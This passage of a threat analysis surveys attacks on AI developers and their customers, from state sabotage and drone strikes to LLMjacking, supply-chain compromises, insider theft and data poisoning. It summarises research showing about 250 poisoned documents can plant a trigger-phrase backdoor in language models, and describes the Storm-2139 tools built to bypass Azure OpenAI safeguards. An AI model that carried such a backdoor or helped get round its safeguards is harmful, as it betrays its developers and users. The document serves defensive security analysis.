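The sabotage could begin with spying and quiet interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A developer who accepts this argument has to assume that its most dangerous attackers will target its most advanced project at about the time the project starts to work.

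A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreements. Let p be the chance, as a rival sees it, that a project will give its owner decisive superiority, D the damage to the rival if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and E the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

s × p × D > E

or, rearranged, if p is greater than E/(sD). Suppose that D is 100 and E is 10, in any units. If sabotage works half the time, the rival should act once p is above 20 percent. If it works one time in ten, the rival should never act, because even certainty about the project would only bring it level.

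Hidden or dispersed sites reduce s. A developer can divide a training run among several data centres, put some of them underground, or keep backups abroad. Its researchers' know-how also survives the bombing of a cluster. The usual reply is that the largest sites can't be hidden from satellites, and that a tightly coordinated run may stop if one part of it fails. A delay might also be enough for a rival that is only a few months behind. This reply is strong while leading models need enormous clusters, but weaker if better methods reduce that need. The Emirati plan to scatter the campus is a small test of the reply, and the planners evidently believe that dispersal helps.

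Unclear thresholds make p easy to misjudge, and a rival that misjudges it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that aerial photographs of a data centre can't show how close a project is to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough in methods might leave no outward sign. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says deterrence needs lines that both sides can recognise and that come early enough to act on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make their intentions and likely responses clearer, and perhaps allow inspections that use AI to verify what a site is doing without exposing its secrets. Inspections would help, but rivals that trusted each other enough to accept them would have less need for sabotage.

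Escalation raises E, and seems the most serious of the three problems. If E is 40 rather than 10, the rival in the example should wait until p is above 80 percent, which may be too late. A state with nuclear weapons might treat a missile strike on its most valuable data centre as an act of war. The authors suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and they expect states to prefer quiet sabotage that is hard to trace. Quiet sabotage lowers E, but it also deters less, because a developer that doesn't know sabotage is making its training runs fail won't be scared off by it.

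The wars of 2026 provide some evidence on the third premise and almost none on the fourth. Drones can clearly disable data centres, even several at once. But Iran and Ukraine were already at war, so hitting one more target added little to the retaliation they faced, and neither was responding to a rival's progress in AI. A peacetime attack on a leading American or Chinese cluster would be a very different decision. Someone building a threat model can therefore treat sabotage by a rival state as plausible without accepting that it makes anyone safer.

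### Data centres as national power

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, have modelled the chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers a country needs to sustain AI that acts on its own. They treat this AI as an instrument of national power, alongside armies and trade. In their model, two competing nations each try to increase their own stock of these resources and reduce the other's. They can reduce a rival's stock with weapons, cyber operations, economic pressure, diplomacy and propaganda, according to Help Net Security.

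The model measures AI capability in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion calculations per second, or a million petaFLOPS. A standard cabinet in the model holds 32 AI chips and delivers about 128 petaFLOPS, so one zettaFLOPS takes about 7,800 cabinets and 250,000 chips. The researchers estimate that the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end chips. On that basis, its theoretical capacity would be about 1.9 zettaFLOPS.

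The researchers assume that a site delivers 90 percent of its theoretical computing power, which is about 1.7 zettaFLOPS for the Indiana site. That seems high for training. Meta reported using roughly 40 percent of its chips' theoretical computing power to train its largest Llama 3 model, and at that rate the Indiana site would deliver about 0.75 zettaFLOPS.

The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to settle such questions. It shows which resources affect which others but contains no numerical simulation, and the researchers describe its forecasts as notional. Defenders can use it to see that power lines and water pipes belong in the threat model, but not to estimate how much AI capability a country would lose if someone cut one.

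Some states have already prepared to attack those supplies. American Security Project, a US think tank, reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, gained long-term access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks. US officials concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water. Nothing in this record shows that the group was targeting AI, but a power cut would affect data centres whatever its intended target.

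### Corrupting a model quietly

A state that wants to avoid a war might prefer to sabotage a rival's model secretly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that attackers could tamper with chips, cables or cooling equipment before a data centre installs them. Attackers could also poison the training data, which doesn't require access to the building.

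The main evidence on poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more data. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to try to create a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. In this experiment, the phrase made the model produce nonsense.

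Poisoning a model with 100 documents didn't work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so under that assumption an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

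The result matters because it removes a protection that developers might have expected from scale. It is also narrower than its fame suggests. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at that size. Producing nonsense on command is a simple behaviour, and the main experiment did not show that the same number of documents could plant something subtle, such as flaws in software that the model writes. It also did not test whether such a backdoor would survive a commercial model's full training and safety checks.

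The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past a developer's filters without knowing which sources the developer will use. A saboteur also needs the documents to reach the right model and produce a useful effect. The low cost of writing 250 documents therefore doesn't by itself make contamination a cheap form of sabotage, which is how Help Net Security's article treats it. A backdoor that leaves the model working normally for everyone who doesn't trigger it also doesn't slow the rival down.

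The nearest thing to a recorded campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes huge numbers of pro-Russian articles but has few readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* used different questions and found a rate of about 5 percent. They thought the main cause was a lack of better sources on obscure topics. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so a repeated falsehood doesn't prove that anyone corrupted their training. The network's operators were trying to influence public opinion and showed no sign of wanting to damage the models.

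### Protest is not attack

Most people who want to stop AI development campaign peacefully. They sign petitions, object to planning applications, march, or go on hunger strike outside an AI company's office, as protesters did in London and San Francisco in September 2025. A company that lists them beside arsonists in its threat model will waste money watching the wrong people and may provoke the hostility it wants to prevent.

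Lawful opposition has stopped far more data-centre construction than violence has. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the US, counted $64 billion of data-centre projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Protesters did not cause all of this, since projects stall for many reasons.

A hostile state might try to exploit this opposition. The Maryland and Sandia researchers say an adversary could amplify public anger about electricity and water. If a state used fake accounts to do this, those accounts would be a security problem, but neighbours worried about their water bills still wouldn't be attackers.

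Civil disobedience, such as blocking an office door, falls between the two. It may break the law, but it doesn't threaten the model or anyone's life. A company can handle it with its ordinary site security.

### Flooding a public service

The easiest way to interrupt a consumer service is a *distributed denial-of-service* attack, which sends it more traffic than it can handle, usually from thousands of hijacked machines at once. On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API suffered repeated outages, which OpenAI attributed to traffic that looked like such an attack. The company had held its first developer conference two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just warned of instability caused by heavy demand, which can look much like an attack at first.

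A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. It accused OpenAI of cooperating with Israel and ChatGPT of bias against Palestinians, so it was protesting a war rather than AI itself. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group and accused it of tens of thousands of attacks on hospitals, government offices and companies. The group also sold access to its tool, and customers of such a business don't need technical skill to attack a target.

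DeepSeek also reported "large-scale malicious attacks" on 27 January 2025, the day its chatbot's popularity shook the American stock market. It restricted new registrations, but existing users could still log in. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, later reported that two networks of hijacked devices had joined the attacks. DeepSeek's sudden fame would have attracted rivals, nationalists and bored teenagers, but the company didn't say who was responsible, and the public evidence doesn't reveal a motive.

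Both companies recovered, and neither reported that the flood of traffic had damaged a model. Traffic sent to a public website doesn't ordinarily reach a training cluster, which doesn't need to accept requests from the public, so a flood is unlikely to stop research even when it disrupts the service for users.

### Violence against buildings and staff

Physical attacks, like traffic floods, require little technical knowledge. In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia because he believed he could knock out much of the internet. He tried to get the explosives from an undercover FBI employee and was sentenced to ten years in prison. He badly misunderstood how the internet works, but an explosion could still have harmed people in the building.

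Other attackers have targeted the power supply. In January 2026, arsonists damaged cables in south-west Berlin and left about 45,000 households without electricity, some for several days in freezing weather. A letter in the name of a far-left group, the Vulkangruppe, claimed responsibility and complained about fossil fuels and AI's energy use. The outage mostly hurt residents. An attack on a shared grid that is meant to hurt a data centre will usually do more harm to its neighbours, because data centres have generators and most flats don't.

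Threats against people have become more serious too. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices after a report that a man once associated with the campaign group Stop AI might want to harm staff. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre said someone had fired 13 shots at his house and left a note opposing data centres.

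Days later, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman wrote that it bounced off the house and that nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Prosecutors said that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. If the allegations are true, this is the clearest case so far of violence intended to stop AI itself.

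The American Security Project, a think tank, says that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres. It doesn't name the sites or dates, so the claim can't support an estimate of how often this happens. The think tank also says, more credibly, that physical attacks on data centres inside the US are more likely to come from Americans than from foreign states.

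Attackers can reach staff more easily than machines, because a data centre may have fences, guards and cameras, while the people who design it live in ordinary houses. Killing or frightening a researcher would not erase a model, but it could delay work that depends on a few people. The harm to the person matters even if the work is not delayed.

### Why difficulty doesn't follow the target

The table compares the main kinds of attack. The difficulty ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume that the attacker wants to do damage rather than steal.

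| Attack | Skill and resources | Examples | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a public service | Low, since attackers can rent the tools | ChatGPT in 2023, probably DeepSeek in 2025 | Hours or days of disruption |
| Threats or violence against staff | Low | San Francisco in 2025 and 2026 | Injury, fear, delayed work |
| Fire or explosives at a building or power line | Low for some damage, much higher for a whole site | Berlin in 2026, the failed Virginia plot | From a brief outage to long repairs |
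| Drone or missile strikes | A military force, though individual drones may be cheap | The Gulf and Russia in 2026 | Months of disruption, permanent loss of data |
| Corrupting training so that it has a chosen effect | High, with knowledge of the developer's data and methods | No confirmed public case at a leading developer | A hidden flaw in every copy of the model |

In the table, the difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker is trying to do as well as on the target. An amateur can flood the public website or set fire to something outside the training cluster, but would have very little chance of planting a chosen flaw in the model being trained there. The table therefore doesn't support a plan that guards the website only against amateurs and the cluster only against states.

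The difficulty of an attack depends largely on how precise it has to be. An arsonist who only wants to start a fire can do so almost anywhere on the site, and an army that wants to take a region offline doesn't care which server fails first. But a spy who wants a model to misbehave only for certain users must understand the training process, avoid the developer's tests and stay hidden until the model is in use.

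## Attackers who want money, accounts, user data or computing power

Attackers who want money can profit from almost any account with a payment card attached, so they need much less precision than attackers trying to corrupt a model. Most publicly recorded losses have fallen on AI developers' customers, whose keys and logins are easier to steal than anything in a research cluster.

| Method | What the criminal takes | Where it sits | Who bears the loss |
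|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling access to models | API keys, cloud credentials, free credits | Customers' devices, code and cloud accounts | The customer, or the company that gave away the credits |
| Selling chatbot logins | Session tokens and passwords | Users' devices | The user |
| Collecting conversations | Chat histories and prompts | Users' browsers, resellers' machines | The user and anyone the conversations mention |
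| Mining cryptocurrency | Computing time | Training clusters open to the internet | The cluster's owner |
| Extortion | Models, code, prompts, private records | Companies that build their own AI, and their suppliers | The company, its staff and its clients |

### Running models on someone else's bill

A criminal who steals a customer's API key can use AI models at that customer's expense or sell the access to others. Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls this *LLMjacking*, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

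Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several such thefts in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the highest totals reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One organisation lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours. A thief who supplied keys to a resale service called Jet Night used them to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models, at an average cost of about $2. That is expensive for a chatbot reply, so many of the calls were probably long coding or research tasks.

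Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts think Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

The thieves earn far less than their victims lose. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million. A competing service, Poison Claude, had only 872 active users when the login security company Okta found a status page its operators had left open. With that many customers, Jet Night would take in about $52,000 a month. In the expected-gain formula, V is modest for these businesses, but the cost of an attempt and the chance of punishment are modest too.

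The worst losses have grown. MSSP Alert described a 2024 attack that left the victim owing $30,000 after three hours, or $10,000 an hour, compared with about $125,000 an hour in the Jet Night case. These extreme cases don't show what a typical theft costs, and victims may persuade their provider to waive part of the bill. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to *cryptojacking*, the older crime of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others pool the stolen access and resell it. The average price of an AI account on the underground forums that Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* ("Attackers save costs by hijacking LLMs").

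Some resellers use free credits instead of stealing from customers. Poison Claude says it gathers accounts that hold them, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Each $100 credit therefore brings in $5 to $15, so defenders can make the business unprofitable by raising the cost of creating a fake account above that. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live selfie, which may be enough to do so. Okta recommends replacing passwords with passkeys, which are credentials tied to a device, but it also sells products that support them.

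### The Storm-2139 case

An account in someone else's name also hides who is using it, which helps anyone who wants a model to produce forbidden material. Microsoft has sued a network it calls Storm-2139, alleging that the network ran a business selling this kind of access.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing customers' API keys and building tools to bypass the safeguards of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives companies access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. CyberScoop reported that people used the stolen accounts to produce thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* says some of these were non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

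In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who are from Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the UK. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls them the main developers of the tools. By then the lawsuit had led to the removal of a website and a code repository, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*.

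Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, which can lead to a service being shut down but not to prison sentences. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred the wider trade much, since Jet Night was advertising on the messaging service Telegram in 2026.

### Stolen logins and private conversations

A thief with a stolen chatbot login can read the victim's past conversations and use the model. Criminals often collect logins with *infostealers*, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session tokens from a computer. A session token is data that keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password or the code sent to the user's phone.

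*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examined a collection of infostealer data released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. These totals include general Google, Microsoft and Amazon logins, so they don't show how many chatbot accounts a buyer could have accessed. The security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins on 101,134 infected machines in the year to May 2023.

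Infostealers infect people indiscriminately. For example, someone downloads a fake copy of a video game, and the malware hidden in it copies every login it finds. Buyers later decide which logins are worth using. Gizmodo reports that some sellers of stolen logins offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

Criminals can also get logins by breaking into companies. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents solved technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator directing them.

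Criminals could use stolen conversations for blackmail or to make a fraud more convincing, but they would first have to find the useful ones. An AI model could search a history of half a million tokens for less than $2.50, based on RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens. No reliable price for stolen chat histories is public, which may mean that the trade is small or that thieves use the histories themselves.

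The clearest cases of conversation theft happened outside the developers' own systems. Around the end of 2025, the security company OX Security found two browser extensions, with about 900,000 users in total, that copied ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and sent them to an outside server. Resellers can collect conversations even more easily, because every question and answer passes through their machines. Okta notes that they can sell this material, and at least one AI developer, SenseTime, has bought recorded Claude conversations. Customers who use a reseller to hide from the developer therefore give their prompts to an unscrupulous business that could sell them.

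Two well-known data exposures at AI developers were accidents. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see other users' conversation titles, and may have revealed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but outsiders don't know whether a criminal had already found it.

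### Training machines hijacked for their chips

Criminals have also reached training clusters without showing much interest in the models. The ShadowRay campaigns exploited Ray, free software that divides a large AI job among many machines. Ray was built to run on an isolated network and doesn't require a login to submit work, so a stranger can run programs on a cluster if its owner connects it to the open internet. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity but remains unpatched because Ray's developers consider the behaviour a design decision.

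The first recorded wave of attacks ran from September 2023 to March 2024. In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz's team at Oligo Security identified a second wave, which they described in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). This time the attackers' software, which mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines, spread from one cluster to another by itself. The attackers also stole data and used the clusters to flood websites with traffic, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but these are only possible victims, and nobody has published a reliable count of actual ones. After the code-hosting site GitLab removed the account that the attackers used to distribute their software, they moved to GitHub within days.

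Using an exposed Ray cluster takes little skill, perhaps OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale, although writing software that spreads by itself takes more. RAND's grades for weight theft would therefore mislead a developer who used them to decide who might reach its training machines. The campaigns provide little evidence about better-protected clusters, such as OpenAI's, which its researchers connected to through a private network in 2024.

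Mining cryptocurrency is also a poor use of expensive AI chips. An attacker who can run a miner on a training cluster may be able to copy the weights stored there or alter the training data, or could sell access to someone who would do so. A defender who finds a miner should therefore check what else the attacker could reach and whether anyone else got in the same way.

An attacker can also break into a company's cloud account and use it to rent AI chips, even if the company has none. In April 2026, someone used an exposed access token to enter a company's Google Cloud account, requested a larger allowance of Nvidia chips and ran several large machines at the company's expense. According to ITmedia, the attacker built a private AI system there and ran it on the victim's data. Microsoft (2026) found similarly mixed aims in attacks on three kinds of AI software. The attackers wanted credentials,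 lasting access and computing power they could turn into money.

### Extortion with a stolen model

Attackers can make money from a stolen model without finding a buyer, by threatening to publish it unless the owner pays. Mandiant worked on several such cases in the second quarter of 2026, involving technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. At one healthcare organisation, the attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model and threatened to publish both. At a company that generates media with AI, attackers took source code, prompts and the scripts that run its models, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* ("Attackers don't just use AI").

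These thefts show that criminals will take a model when they find one, but not that they can reach a leading developer's weights, which are usually much better protected than a hospital's files. The drug research and private records may also have given the criminals more leverage than the model did.

Paying a ransom for stolen weights would be a bad bargain for a developer, because the thief could keep a copy and sell it later. The developer might still pay to delay a leak if the model is unreleased and a few months of secrecy are worth more than the ransom. If customers can already use the model, the threat would depend more on how dangerous the model is without safeguards.

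### Supply chain attacks

In a *supply chain attack*, the attacker tampers with a product that the victims trust, usually software. AI developers use many of the same free software packages in their research and consumer services, so one malicious update can affect both.

LiteLLM is a package that lets an application use many companies' models through a single connection, and the machines it runs on often hold API keys for several of those companies. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. This gave the group the credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, which it used to release two malicious ones, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. Malware in those versions collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and AI keys. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply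 Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Software generated that summary, so the figures are best taken as rough.

Mercor was one of the victims. The company, valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected, so the attackers probably didn't target it specifically. But Lapsus$, an extortion group, then put up for auction what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data.

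Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A class action covering more than 40,000 people followed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the stolen material may include methods that leading developers use to train their models. If so, criminals obtained algorithmic insights through a supplier without attacking the developers. Halborn, a security company, warns that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could also help someone poison it.

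A North Korean group used the same kind of attack on Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. According to CrowdStrike (2026), developers download Axios 100 million times a week, and the attack probably exposed millions of users. The victims would have included all kinds of organisations that build web software, and only a small minority would have been AI companies.

| Attack | What the attacker chose | Who else it affected |
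|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A package used alongside AI keys | Mercor and thousands of other organisations |
| Auction of Mercor's data | A supplier with valuable clients, once the data was in hand | The clients, and the experts whose records Mercor held |
| Axios | A package with enormous reach | Anyone who installed the malicious version |

The reasons for choosing LiteLLM and Axios are inferred from what the attackers took or could reach. An attack can hit a developer by chance, then target it deliberately a week later, once someone has sorted the stolen credentials and recognised the developer's name. Google expects other attackers to copy TeamPCP, partly because the group's malware is now freely available, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

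The Mercor breach may also explain the claims of unauthorised access to Mythos, the restricted Claude model, that Anthropic was investigating in April 2026. Halborn states as fact that unauthorised people used the model, apparently after working out how access to it was organised. This is one security company's account, so the route remains uncertain. If the account is correct, these people got in using information from a supplier, whereas the Russian-speaking criminal operation's direct attacks had failed.

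### States that act like criminals or spy on users

North Korea steals money to fund its government, and its citizens take remote technology jobs under false names and send back their pay. Such a state may find an AI company's payroll or cryptocurrency as attractive as its models.

China probably hijacks computing power more for secrecy than to save money. In September 2026, Google reported suspected activity by UNC6508, a group it links to China, that involved running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) inside breached cloud accounts. No AI developer can see what someone types into such a model on a hospital's or university's cloud machine, and a state that can pay for a long espionage campaign can presumably afford some chips. UNC6508 has also sought proprietary AI research from academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, according to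 Infosecurity Magazine.

The April intruder who ran an AI system on a victim's cloud account used much the same method. Investigators can't tell from a hijacking alone whether the attacker is a thief or a spy, so a company that treats every hijacking as billing fraud could miss a spy stealing its research.

There is no public case of a state breaking into a major chatbot's store of conversations. Google said in early 2026 that it had not seen state-backed groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products, according to *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. That statement covers only what Google observed in the last quarter of 2025.

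There are good reasons to expect such attempts. CrowdStrike says a Chinese group it calls Sunrise Panda repeatedly targeted email systems at technology companies in East and Southeast Asia that could give access to government communications. Officials who ask a chatbot to improve a draft policy may reveal as much as they would in an email.

Spies also have easier ways to read conversations than breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic. They can buy infostealer data, infect a particular person's laptop or run a reselling service themselves. Okta found that Chinese-language resellers appear to outnumber English-language ones and operate on a larger scale. A Chinese agency could probably obtain prompts from an operator within its reach. A government may also demand records through a court order, which isn't an attack in this sense because the government has legal authority. For most users, the devices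 and middlemen they rely on are probably a greater danger than the developer's database.

### Why there is no visible market in stolen frontier weights

The security company Rapid7 reports that criminals openly sell API keys, chatbot accounts and supposedly unrestricted AI tools, and that some of these tools are little more than renamed public models. There is no public record of anyone selling a leading developer's stolen weights. The simplest explanation is that criminals don't have any, but there are also several reasons they might not try very hard to get them.

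One problem with selling stolen model weights is the shortage of buyers. A state or a rival developer could use the weights, but a state can attempt the theft itself and a rival can distil a public model. A buyer would also struggle to verify the weights before paying. A seller could offer a test of the stolen model but secretly pass the buyer's questions to the developer's real service, a trick that resellers of stolen access could easily adapt. And because weights are easy to copy, the first buyer could become a competing seller. A thief would therefore do best to sell once, privately and for a high price, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a sale.

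Hardware adds to the cost, though perhaps less than people assume. Suppose a stolen model takes up one terabyte. The eight Nvidia B300 chips in a single server have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold it. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, the server would cost $28,800 for 30 days. A reseller charging $60 a month would need 480 subscribers to cover that, and Poison Claude already has more users than that. A stronger reason not to steal a model is that a reseller with stolen keys pays no rent and doesn't need engineers to keep the model running. Sophos, another security company, finds that people on underground forums still ask each other for help with basic setup.

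Free open-weight models further reduce demand for stolen models. A criminal who wants to write phishing emails can download one and remove its safeguards, which is easier than stealing a better model. For harder work, such as finding new software flaws, a stolen account on a commercial service gives access to a stronger model without the need to host it.

The police attention an attack would attract may also affect which targets criminals choose. The theft of a leading model would probably draw in intelligence agencies as well as the police, while a stolen API key often leads only to a disputed bill. The criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, in May 2021 and announced within about a week that it was shutting down. Researchers believe that members of the group soon returned under another name, so heavy pressure may stop a gang only temporarily if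 its home country protects it.

Several changes could create a market for stolen models. If developers blocked most fake accounts and stolen keys, resellers would lose their cheap supply and might find it worthwhile to host a stolen model. They could avoid paying rent for chips by running it on hijacked ones, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing with free models. Better small models would also make hosting cheaper, although a model that small might be available for free. A state could create demand immediately by offering a large enough reward.

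Criminals would probably gain most from stealing the weights of restricted models such as Mythos. If the strongest cyber abilities are not for sale to the public, an ordinary stolen account won't provide them, and free models may take months or years to catch up. Criminals would first try to steal access from an approved organisation, since that takes fewer steps than stealing the weights. A high price for such access on underground markets would be an early sign that the weights had become worth stealing for money.

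## Insiders and AI agents that already have access

Employees and contractors already have some access to a developer's systems, whereas criminals have to steal it. The *AI agents* that developers run inside their research environments also have some access. These agents are models that can act on their own over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer.

### Access in place of skill

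In the earlier example, an outsider with a 50 percent chance at each of five steps reaches the weights about 3 percent of the time. An equally skilled engineer whose job already covers the first three steps has only two left and succeeds 25 percent of the time. To do as well, the outsider would need a 76 percent chance at every step. The engineer also knows which files matter, and opening them looks like ordinary work.

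An insider's access depends on their job. Research engineers handle training code and sometimes weights, which an outside group might fail to reach even after months. Support staff have no reason to enter a training cluster, but they may need to see customers' accounts. Contractors who grade a chatbot's answers read real conversations. Some who did this work for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that they often saw users' names and phone numbers.

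The clearest thefts of user data by insiders happened outside AI. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. The theft affected about 69,000 people. States also recruit insiders. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics. A chatbot company's support staff would have similar opportunities to steal data, depending on how much of users' conversations they can open.

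### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Together, they explained how to build training infrastructure. The charges did not concern model weights.

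While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

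In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Many descriptions of the case mention only the jury's verdict, so they are out of date on the espionage counts.

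On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding is appealing. In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

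In an August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding was persistent, but nothing in the public account suggests unusual skill. He still took material that a capable outside group would have struggled to collect.

Lawyers for a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway. If the lawyers were right about the access, the case is more worrying for security teams, because many other people could have done the same.

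The penalty was also modest. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier deterrence example had an expected gain of $1 million and a 30 percent chance of punishment, so only a penalty above about $3.3 million would deter them. Ding's fine and restitution come to about $214,000. A year in prison and a ruined career would therefore have to be as bad as losing more than $3.1 million, which may be true for only some engineers.

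In August 2025, the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI, a domestic rival. This alleged route is simpler than espionage because an engineer who changes employers can carry know-how to a competitor that has the chips and staff to use it.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for what it called malicious interference with a research team's model training. The company confirmed this in October, after rumours of much greater damage had spread on Chinese social media, including claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars.

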